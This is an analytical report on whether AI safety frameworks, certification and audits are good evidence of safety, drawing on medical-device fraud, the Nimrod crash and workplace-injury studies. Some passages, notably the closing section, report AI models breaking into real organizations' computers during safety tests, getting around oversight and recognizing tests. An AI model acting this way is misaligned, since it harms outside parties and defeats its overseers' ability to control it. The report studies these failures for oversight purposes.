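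Some harms may not be on the list of things to test. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators in several fields rely on companies to manage risk through governance, in which staff identify risks, add safeguards, watch for failures and improve the safeguards. This assumes that people can foresee the risks. An AI agent gets its goal from the user but chooses its own means, so it can cause harm in ways that nobody listed. The researchers focus mainly on firms that use AI, such as banks and online platforms. They note that developers know more about a model's limitations than these firms do but less about how people will use it, so developers also have trouble foreseeing risks.

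**The process may not cover the model.** In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match the laws in California and the EU. Its risk processes cover models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but they cover internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Anthropic's regular risk reports include an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than models in earlier reports. Any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. In most other cases, the company needs some idea of how risky a model is before the model qualifies for the full assessment.

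Both companies have done more than these minimums. Anthropic's August report has a section on its coverage of unreleased models, and Williams and Freund consider reporting on internal models a meaningful step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Anyone relying on an audit would still have to check which of these documents the auditor used.

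**Models and rules change between audits.** Claude went through several generations in the year after Anthropic received its ISO certificate. Anthropic's safety framework changed even faster in 2026, with five versions taking effect between February 24 and July 8, so an annual review of that period would have to work out which version applied on which day. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, changed too slowly. Most of it dated from December 2023, and in August 2026 the company said that it no longer fit the systems OpenAI was building, according to Constantin. Before then, an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI was following a framework the company would soon describe as out of date.

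### The published critiques

Critics with a background in risk management have objected to these frameworks since 2023, soon after Anthropic published the first one. They point out that nuclear regulators start by deciding how much risk is tolerable. The US benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is one event in 10,000 years of operation. The AI frameworks start from capabilities and don't state what chance of catastrophe the company would accept, so an outsider can't tell whether the threshold is sensible. The critics also objected to escape clauses, because every developer believes it is more responsible than its rivals and so could use the clause in good faith.

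Later events have supported the objection to escape clauses. Anthropic's original clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. By the second version of the policy, the clause could apply if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's main commitment, for much the same competitive reason.

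The objection about numbers is weaker as an argument for ISO-style risk management, which some of the critics prefer. Under ISO's standards, the company chooses its own risk criteria. It could set a numerical limit that is far too high and still conform, or set a good limit and have no way to check whether it meets it. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor core will fail because they understand many of the ways it can fail, but nobody understands frontier models that well.

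Defenders reply that the critics compare the frameworks with the wrong alternative. *RSPs are pauses done right* argues that scaling policies are concrete enough for companies and governments to adopt, and that early commitments can be built on even if they have explicit gaps. Later events partly support this. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund consider them a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. But a framework can be a good basis for legislation and still be poor evidence about a particular model, so this reply does not answer the objection about numbers.

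*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI imply more confidence than is justified. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to be disastrous, but they speak for themselves. In places they insert words that they think the companies left out. For example, where Google DeepMind describes the safeguards for models "reaching" a critical capability level, they add "assessed as" before the verb. The distinction matters because a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. If a model crosses a threshold and the tests miss it, the records will contain a completed test, a result below the threshold and a signed approval. The developer will have followed its rules, and an auditor will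 find no sign of the error.

Collman and colleagues also found a contradiction in Anthropic's March 2025 policy. The company said it would make a compelling case that the threats it did not evaluate posed no substantial risk. But it also said it had left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues think a company that understands a risk poorly should report a wide range for it rather than omit it. They want companies to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the rate at which their tests miss things.

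Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, gives some reason to doubt that this is possible yet. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls that Anthropic added protections against weapons misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects AI developers to face this kind of uncertainty for a long time. Any risk estimate Anthropic published would have been little more than a guess, although Collman and colleagues would say that a guess with wide error bars is better than none.

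Some of Collman and colleagues' criticism is now out of date. They reviewed the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025. In the limitations section of its August risk report, Anthropic allows that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and recognize tests more often, than it believes. It grades its main claims in words, for example calling severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". It also claims that its threat modeling is sufficient, which is presumably the claim Collman and colleagues would most want to see defended.

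Karnofsky defends the policy, but he also warns that people inside a company who think a requirement is unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and not its spirit. He and the GovAI analysts both worry that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a pause or very expensive security, staff have a reason to find that it has not. A strict rule can therefore weaken the evidence about whether the company has followed it. Karnofsky replies to those who dismiss process altogether that the policy got Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons. He doesn't think this would have happened without a policy like this.

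A third critique is that a framework may oblige a company to do little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the provisions of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by how strongly they push the company to act, on a scale that includes "allow", "encourage", "request" and "demand". It finds that the framework requests, but does not demand, tests for three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the internal safety group, sets its budget and staffing, can act without it and can reject its advice, though the board may reverse his decisions. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them.

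Some of these criticisms are weaker than they sound. Coggins and colleagues define a demand as something that nobody can work around, and note that the framework is only a PDF file. By that definition, no voluntary policy could demand anything, and few laws could. They compare the three risks with a list of 24 that includes inequality and environmental harm, which a document about mass-casualty events would not be expected to cover. The clause about rivals applies only if OpenAI confirms the rival's release, announces the change publicly, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Coggins and colleagues give these conditions in an endnote. They also say that chief executive Sam Altman co-leads the board's safety committee. He did when OpenAI set up the committee in 2024, but he left it later that year.

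The finding about the chief executive's powers still holds after these corrections, and it matters most for an audit. If he overruled the safety group and released a model it considered too dangerous, he would be using a power the framework gives him. An auditor could record the decision as conforming, as long as the board had been able to review it. His control over resources is also a current concern. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

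OpenAI's best reply is what it did with the framework in 2026. *Path to Astra*, published in September, announced that the company's Astra model had met the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity, "Critical". OpenAI chose that classification voluntarily, even though it meant the model needed stronger safeguards before release. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

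This is good evidence that OpenAI took its framework seriously in that instance. It does not contradict Coggins and colleagues, who make a claim about what the document guarantees and acknowledge that they did not study how it interacts with regulation. California's attorney general can now penalize a large developer for breaking its published framework, but would have little to enforce if the framework gave the chief executive the power to overrule and he used it.

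## Have certified makers in other industries sold unsafe products?

Certified makers in other industries have sold unsafe products, and courts or official inquiries have reconstructed some of these failures in detail. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled certified breast implants with industrial silicone and hid this from its auditors for years. Engineers completed a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft without addressing the danger that destroyed one in 2006. Frontier AI developers have held certificates for only a short time, so older industries provide better evidence of how such checks fail.

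### How PIP kept its certificate

PIP sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. To sell them in the EU, it needed a CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that its product meets EU requirements. For riskier medical devices, the manufacturer must first choose and hire a notified body, a private certifier approved by a national government. PIP chose a subsidiary of TÜV Rheinland, a German testing group.

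According to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, PIP asked TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system for design, manufacture and final inspection, and to examine the design dossier, the manufacturer's own description of the product. TÜV Rheinland therefore reviewed the implant on paper, which an ISO auditor would not do. But nobody had asked it to confirm that the implants leaving the factory matched the dossier.

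Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP, all announced in advance, and never examined its business records or ordered an inspection of the implants, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. In March 2010, inspectors from the French medicines regulator discovered that PIP was using industrial silicone, and TÜV Rheinland then suspended the certificates. The medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the implants were rupturing abnormally often and that PIP had filled them with a cheap homemade gel to save money.

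Olivier Aumaître, a lawyer for a victims' association, told reporters that 400,000 women worldwide were affected, though his figure may be too high because he was seeking compensation for them. The French health ministry advised all the women concerned to have their implants removed as a precaution, according to a summary of the case by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). Later British and EU reviews found that the implants ruptured more often than other makers' but found no evidence that they caused cancer.

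In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says PIP deceived everyone, including the health authorities, through a large and sophisticated fraud. PIP always declared that it used the approved gel, gave the auditors design dossiers, batch records and manufacturing instructions to match, and hid any evidence of other materials. TÜV Rheinland adds that the rules required it to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants. Criminal courts agreed that TÜV Rheinland was a victim and convicted PIP and its managers of defrauding it. The Cour de cassation made that outcome final in 2018.

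An auditor could have found the fraud without opening an implant, by comparing PIP's purchases of approved gel with its sales. Suppose a factory sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, so it needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show that it bought only 10 tonnes of the approved gel, about two-thirds of the implants must contain something else. These numbers are invented, but PIP's real purchases also fell well short of what its sales required. Comparing PIP's manufacturing instructions with its batch records would have revealed much less, because PIP wrote both and they agreed.

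### What the courts expected of the certifier

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the unapproved silicone if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that the purpose of certification is to meet the conditions for selling a product, not to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything. Schmitt appealed again, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the medical device directive required.

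The EU court ruled in February 2017 that the directive allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices and examine business records, but placed no general duty on them to do so. They did have a duty "to be alert", and if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate could stand. The court also held that the role of notified bodies under the directive was meant to protect patients, but that the conditions for liability were a matter for national law. In June 2017, the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim.

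A weakness of this duty is that a certifier has to investigate only if it already has evidence of a problem, but some of the best evidence comes from investigating. French courts have been considering for more than a decade whether TÜV Rheinland had enough evidence to require an investigation.

In 2013, the commercial court in Toulon found both the certifier TÜV Rheinland and its French subsidiary liable. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that a Paris court then cleared TÜV Rheinland in a separate case brought by one patient. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned the Toulon judgment. In January 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff in another case, which involved 20,000 victims in 14 countries.

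The Cour de cassation revived the original case in 2018. As the law firm Jones Day explains in *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies*, the judges relied on the auditors' own statement that they had checked PIP's raw material records. If they had, they should have investigated further, and they might have found that PIP's gel purchases bore no relation to the number of implants it sold. French judges have also identified other warning signs, including large and repeated departures from the approved sterilization system and problems in how PIP handled complaints.

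Three appeal courts reached very different decisions in 2021. The Paris court held TÜV Rheinland partly liable but rejected many of the claims, and TÜV Rheinland complained that this contradicted a ruling by the Versailles court a few months earlier. In May 2023, the Cour de cassation overturned all or part of the three judgments and sent the case to an appeal court in Lyon. TÜV Rheinland calls that decision another step in the dispute and says it can appeal whatever Lyon decides. But Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the judges had definitively confirmed the certifier's liability, and quoted them as finding that it had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. Both accounts could be right if the judges settled that TÜV Rheinland was at fault but left open who could claim and how much.

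In January and June 2024, judges again held that the certifier could be liable, because it should have made inspections, either unannounced or prompted by the facts of the case, that could have revealed the defect. These are the latest rulings listed in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, a guide for lawyers (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025).

French judges have mostly concluded that TÜV Rheinland missed signs it should have acted on, while the criminal courts found that PIP had defrauded the auditor. Both can be true, since a fraudster can fool a careless auditor more easily than a careful one.

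The PIP case is weaker evidence against certifying AI developers than it first appears. The company broke existing rules, and anyone who analyzed the gel could have compared it with a written specification. An AI developer that lied to an auditor about which tests it ran would be in a similar position. Better auditing can catch more breaches of this kind, but it cannot catch unsafe models from developers who follow their rules. One notorious case also does not show how often certified manufacturers cheat, which would take statistics on many certified firms.

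### Adding the product to the audit

The EU adopted a stricter Medical Device Regulation in 2017 and has applied it since May 2021. Notified bodies still audit the quality system, but they must now also visit the factory unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of devices against the technical documentation. For the highest-risk devices, which include breast implants, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of finished devices, a comparison nobody made at PIP.

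Testing even a few products can be very effective against this kind of fraud. If a share $p$ of a factory's implants contains the wrong gel, and an inspector picks $n$ of them at random, the chance that at least one is bad is

$$P(\text{detect})=1-(1-p)^n$$

If two-thirds of the implants were bad, as in the invented factory above, a random sample of three would expose the fraud 96% of the time. But TÜV Rheinland did not get eight such chances from its eight visits, because it announced them and PIP could prepare for each one.

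The EU may relax these checks. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December 2025, would limit unannounced audits to "for-cause" audits, made in response to some sign of trouble. Routine surveillance audits, now yearly, could take place every two years if a device had shown no safety problems, and certifiers could replace some site visits with remote audits. The Commission's evaluation had found that the 2017 rules were making devices safer, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. Certifiers were overloaded, and some manufacturers had stopped supplying devices, which also harms patients. The law firm Osborne Clarke writes in *Proposed EU medtech laws seek more predictable and efficient notified body oversight* (2026) that the Commission would later set the details of unannounced audits and sample tests,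 based on each device's type and risk.

MedTech Europe (2026), the device makers' trade association, welcomes the change and argues that certifiers could concentrate on manufacturers whose compliance history or safety reports give reason for concern. The TÜV-Verband, whose members are certifiers that sell these audits, warned in *Medizinprodukte*, a press release from July 2026, that inspectors would often discover defects only after someone became suspicious or a patient was hurt. It also complained that the reform endangers its members' finances. On December 3, the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform, according to the Pharmazeutische Zeitung, a German pharmacy journal. The TÜV-Verband said the same day that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety.

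The certifiers have a point despite their interest in the outcome. A for-cause rule would bring the law closer to the duty the EU court described in 2017, under which a certifier had to investigate further only once it had evidence of a problem. At PIP, nobody investigated further despite the evidence in the purchase records. Random visits can expose fraud that nobody yet suspects. Manufacturers reply that most factories are honest and that visiting them uses up inspectors' time, which is a fair argument if certifiers are good at recognizing warning signs.

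### The Nimrod safety case

Surprise visits and laboratory tests can expose a product that doesn't match its specification, but they are less useful when the specified design is itself dangerous. On September 2, 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in midair on a routine mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) recounted in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

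*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the design flaws behind the fire had been in the aircraft for decades. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod that was meant to find such flaws before they killed anyone. It had not bought a certificate for the aircraft from a certifier.

BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, drew up the safety case with the ministry's Nimrod project team. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, an essay in the London Review of Books. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", so much of the work was unfinished. Haddon-Cave also found errors of fact and analysis throughout the rest.

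According to Haddon-Cave, nobody acted on the gaps in the documents mainly because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", as it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore had little reason to look hard for dangers, and the task became a matter of filling in forms. A long record of safe flights is some evidence that a fatal fire is rare, but it is weak evidence about a design flaw that causes a disaster only when several things go wrong at once. An aging aircraft may also leak more than it used to.

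The people who should have checked the work also relied on one another. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's representatives gave the impression in 2004 that they had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without checking it properly. The project team later rated the fire risk from the hot pipe as tolerable. The case therefore involved concealment, although nobody had faked an aircraft part or a test record. A customer or adviser who read the reports could still have counted the open hazards.

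Other warnings went unheeded. In 1998, a review team reported low staffing, declining experience and overstretch among the people who kept the Nimrods flying, according to the Haddon-Cave review's chapter on the ministry. Managers at the ministry were under pressure to cut costs by 20% in five years, which drew their attention away from airworthiness. In November 2004, four months before BAE and the project team completed the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Haddon-Cave as writing that the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

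A process auditor would have found much to approve. The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, the project had a budget and an independent adviser, and the customer had formally accepted the work. Critics of process conformity often recommend safety cases because, unlike ISO certificates, they are about the product. But the Nimrod team produced one without doing enough of the analysis it was supposed to record. *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, an article on the Human Factors 101 website, calls the result a documentary rather than an analytical exercise. It quotes Lord Cullen, who investigated a fatal British rail crash, as saying that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

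Haddon-Cave called this safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident, which implies that competent analysts would have caught the danger. That is plausible, because the fire risk was already on the safety case's list of hazards, but he made that judgment after the fire, when he knew which hazard mattered.

He made 84 recommendations, according to his 2013 speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. He wanted the ministry to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none. He also wanted the cases to be short, easy to understand and written in-house by people who knew the aircraft. In 2010, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, a separate regulator for its aircraft.

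A company can write its own safety case and still let outsiders test it, so writing the case in-house need not repeat the mistake at PIP, where the certifier trusted the company's own documents too much. What the outsiders do then matters more than their independence. QinetiQ was independent of BAE, yet it approved a safety case with open hazards that it could have counted.

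## Do certified organizations have better safety records?

To find out whether certified organizations are safer on average, researchers need to compare many of them with many similar uncertified ones, using a harm they can count in both groups. Notorious failures such as PIP's implants and the Nimrod fire can't provide that comparison, but workplace injuries suit it well. For years, the main international standard for managing workplace safety was OHSAS 18001, which took effect in 1999 and has since been replaced by ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 prescribed procedures and set no limit on harm, so a factory with a high injury rate could conform. If the certificate were only paperwork, certified workplaces should have about the same injury rate as similar uncertified ones.

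Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) found in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* that certified workplaces in the United States have fewer injuries than uncertified ones. They matched certification records from 1995 to 2016 with the injury figures that workplaces report to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast by the certifier LRQA about a draft of the study, ten certification bodies shared the name, address and certification date of every US site they had certified, just over 1,300 sites in total. The Bureau surveys nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and private employers must respond even if they are not certified.

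### Selection and treatment

Certified workplaces can be safer than others for two reasons. Safe companies may be more likely to apply (a selection effect), or the work of getting and keeping the certificate may prevent injuries (a treatment effect).

In a draft paper, Viswanathan and colleagues found that companies with good safety records were more likely to apply for certification, although the standard doesn't require a good record. Each additional injury or illness at a workplace was associated with 21% lower odds that it would adopt the standard within two years. For cases serious enough to cause lost working time, the figure was 36%.

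To estimate the treatment effect, the researchers paired each certified workplace with an uncertified one that had looked about equally likely to seek a certificate. This is called matching. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups from the years before certification to the years after, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose certified factories went from 50 cases a year per 1,000 workers to 36, while their matched counterparts went from 50 to 45, perhaps because machines everywhere were getting safer. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the certificate with a 28% fall. Difference-in-differences removes the part that happened anyway:

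$$1-\frac{36/50}{45/50}=0.20$$

These numbers are invented, but the study's real estimate for all injury and illness cases is also 20%. For cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties, it is 24%.

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend if nobody had been certified. That could be wrong. A new plant manager who cares about safety might apply for a certificate and also replace worn-out machine guards, and the method would then attribute the effect of the new guards to certification. The sample is also smaller than 1,300. According to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance...*, the researchers focused on roughly 300 certified sites, probably because the Bureau surveys only a sample of workplaces each year. BSI and other certifiers have claimed more than the data support. For instance, Bureau Veritas'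 *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) claims that the study "eliminates all doubt".

A buyer choosing between two suppliers can use the certificate whether certification made the supplier safer (a treatment effect) or attracted one that was already safe (a selection effect). Only the treatment effect matters to a regulator considering compulsory certification, because the selection effect disappears once everyone has to apply.

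### Studies that find less

A Danish study found that certified workplaces were safer than uncertified ones, but not that they became safer after certification. In *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024) used national registers to compare 805 workplaces that obtained a certificate with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. Two years before certification, the future certificate holders already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents. Three years after it, their risk was 15% lower, almost the same difference. The risk of reportable accidents overall did not fall either.

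Companies may have fixed hazards while preparing for their first audit, in which case certification caused some of the early gap. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest later improvement. But the data provide no evidence that Danish workplaces became safer after certification.

*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) found that in Spain, certificates were more common in industries with more accidents. The study used interviews with managers at 5,147 companies, of which 1,898 counted as certified. The researchers suggest that companies in dangerous industries seek certificates to look responsible. This is compatible with the American result, since dangerous industries could certify more often while the safer companies within each industry are the ones that apply.

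Overall, certified Spanish companies had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified ones had 62, a difference that could be due to chance. Certification explained about 0.1% of the variation between companies. The gap was much larger in construction, where certified builders had 105 and uncertified builders had 186. But the certified builders were also larger, and larger companies tended to have lower accident rates. Even the certified builders had more than three times the accident rate of uncertified companies in finance and real estate, so a certificate is of little use for judging a company's accident rate without knowing its industry.

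Certified companies also had about 13 times the rate of fatal accidents, 0.59 per 1,000 employees against 0.05, but a few deaths at very small companies could explain this. The researchers seem to have averaged each company's own rate. If so, one death in a company of ten people counts as 100 per 1,000, and 11 such deaths among the 1,898 certified companies would account for the whole 0.59. The certification data may also be unreliable, since a third of the farming and fishing companies supposedly held this voluntary certificate, which seems high. Because the data are a snapshot, they cannot show whether any company improved.

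The successor standard, ISO 45001, has been studied less. *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) compared 652 pairs of Korean manufacturing workplaces. Safety representatives at certified sites rated their management higher on safety leadership and on involving workers, but injuries and deaths did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Certified sites averaged 0.24 injuries, 27% fewer than the 0.33 at uncertified sites. That difference is about as large as the American effect, but with so few injuries per site it could easily be chance. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that certification prevents injuries, but it is only weak evidence against it.

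### What the Canadian audits add

In Canadian provinces, companies can earn a Certificate of Recognition by passing a safety audit. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...*, matched 346 certified companies in Ontario with 310 others. Injuries that led to lost working time fell 28% more in the certified group. They found no effect in small companies or outside construction, and they warn that unmeasured differences between companies that seek certification and those that don't may explain part of the effect within construction.

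A much larger study in Alberta gives reason to doubt how much certification prevents injuries. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program...* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) covered 14,377 certified companies. Lost-time injuries fell 14% more than at matched companies, but disabling injuries fell only 3% more. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program...* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) suggests this may be because certified companies more often gave injured workers modified duties, so their injuries were no longer counted as lost-time. That may be good for the workers, but it doesn't prevent injuries, so a drop in lost-time injuries can overstate how much safer a certified company has become.

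Sivaraj and colleagues also mistake selection for an effect of certification. They list Denmark as a country where OHSAS 18001 reduced accidents by 15%, but Dyreborg and colleagues found no support for an effect.

Canadian auditors score the companies they visit, and an outsider can learn more from the scores than from the certificate, which is the same for every company that passes. Link2Build's *Measuring the 'COR effect'* reports that injury rates differed clearly between companies that just reached the pass mark of 80% and those that scored 96% or more. Six of the audit's 14 elements, including hazard assessment, training, inspections and incident investigation, accounted for most of the difference. In Tennessee, by contrast, restaurants that caused outbreaks scored about the same as other restaurants. Scores seem to be useful when they measure things that prevent the harm in question.

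Certification also compares reasonably well with government safety inspections, the obvious alternative. McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues found that these inspections generally did not reduce injury claims in construction, manufacturing or transportation in Alberta.

### Hospitals during and after an inspection

Research on hospitals is similarly mixed. Commins's *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* reports that 3,337 American hospitals accredited by independent bodies had no better outcomes than 1,063 reviewed by state agencies. Both groups had been inspected, so the study did not compare accreditation with no inspection. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a literature review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported none, and no study found overall harm.

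*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared death rates at 1,984 hospitals during surprise inspections with rates at the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. Among Medicare patients, 7.03% of those admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. Adjusting for differences between the patients narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 people admitted during inspections.

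The hospitals didn't choose the week of their inspection, so selection is an unlikely explanation. Inspection apparently made staff more careful, and the benefit disappeared once the inspectors left. An auditor who visits an AI developer once a year may likewise see the company at its most careful.

### Does the finding carry over to frontier AI?

Taken together, these studies show that certified workplaces are often somewhat safer than comparable ones, partly because safer companies apply and in some places probably because certification helps. There is some reason to expect a larger benefit in frontier AI development, which is complex. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that among 211 American manufacturers, the gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads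 quickly to others.

However, companies have long known how forklifts, ladders and unguarded machines hurt people, and managers who handle these hazards badly soon see the results in the factory's injury log. Developers of frontier models are still discovering the hazards, and the worst outcomes may come without such early warning.

The COVID-19 pandemic offers a rough test of how a safety program copes with a new hazard. In November 2019, Ontario began paying rebates to companies that completed a series of safety topics. Sivaraj and colleagues matched 1,680 participants with similar companies. When COVID-19 claims are excluded, participants had 9% to 11% fewer lost-time injuries, depending on when they joined. With those claims included, the program had no statistically significant effect. Among the earliest participants, claims in the first year were 23% higher than expected, though chance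 can't quite be ruled out. The program's designers hadn't planned for a pandemic, and they added topics on it in 2020.

This is weaker evidence against such programs than it first appears. For companies that joined after March 2020, the estimate was still 11% with COVID-19 included, though less certain. The pandemic was also partly outside any employer's control. Still, the result suggests that a program's record with familiar hazards is a poor predictor of how it will handle an unfamiliar one.

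Standards also do less to reduce harms that are not their main focus. *Quality Management and Job Quality*, a study of nearly 1,000 matched companies in California, found that injury rates fell slightly after companies adopted the general quality standard ISO 9001, but total injury costs did not. ISO/IEC 42001 is similarly broad, so it might greatly improve a developer's record-keeping but barely improve its hacking tests.

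The numbers are a further obstacle. Suppose sites without a certificate average $\lambda_1$ harmful events a year and sites with one average $\lambda_2$. Under the simplest assumptions, researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting the difference need about this many site-years in each group:

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2}$$

If certification cuts a factory's injuries from 20 a year to 16, 18 factory-years of data from each group, certified and uncertified, are enough in principle to detect the effect, though real data are messier and need more. If an AI developer caused a severe incident once every ten years and certification halved that rate, the proportional effect would be much larger, but researchers would need about 470 developer-years in each group. That would take 47 years with ten developers in each. There are not that many frontier developers,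 and several of the leading ones are already certified, which leaves few to compare them with.

### What a comparable AI study would need

A feasible study would have to include the hundreds or thousands of companies that build or sell ordinary AI products, not just frontier developers. Certifiers would have to share their lists of certified companies, as the ten did for Viswanathan and colleagues, preferably with audit scores and the names of companies that failed.

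Researchers would also need to know which products each certificate covers. Some earlier workplace studies had injury data only for whole companies, even though only some of the companies' sites were certified. The same mismatch can occur with AI certificates if a company certifies one product and another causes the harm.

The outcome would have to be frequent, and outsiders would have to be able to measure it the same way at every company. For example, a fixed team of testers could use new attacks to measure how often a product leaks private data or ignores its safeguards, over several years before and after certification. Incident reports would be less useful unless every company had to file them, because a certified company with good logging could look worse than a careless one that never notices its incidents. California requires reports only from frontier developers and only for serious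 incidents, so its rule won't produce data like the Bureau's.

To separate the effect of certification from differences in which companies seek it, a certifier with a waiting list could draw lots to decide which applicants to audit first. The companies still waiting would be a fair comparison group because they also chose to apply. Some of them might start improving before their audit, as the Danish companies may have done, so researchers would have to begin testing before the draw.

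Such a study could show a buyer whether certified chatbots and hiring tools fail less often. It would be much weaker evidence about frontier models, because a lower rate of everyday failures doesn't establish a lower chance of catastrophe. In Spain, certified companies had fewer minor accidents than uncertified companies but more deaths. The difference in deaths may well have been due to chance, but nobody could have predicted it from the minor accidents.

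## What did Anthropic's pre-release checks miss?

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organizations' computers during the company's own safety tests. By then it already had most of what defenders of risk processes recommend. It had published a safety framework, released system cards with its models, and held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025, although the certificate seems mainly to cover services for business customers.

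Anthropic also audited its models for bad dispositions before release. In these alignment audits, an automated auditor makes up a situation, simulates the people and computers in it, and tries to provoke the model into misbehaving. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use the model widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behavior appeared only after this review, while staff were using the model and monitoring it. It argues that tests before deployment are necessary but cannot be the main means of control.

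METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also tested Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, before its release. It ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The evaluation measured the model's capabilities and did not cover how it tended to behave when a task went wrong.

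### What Anthropic found in its own records

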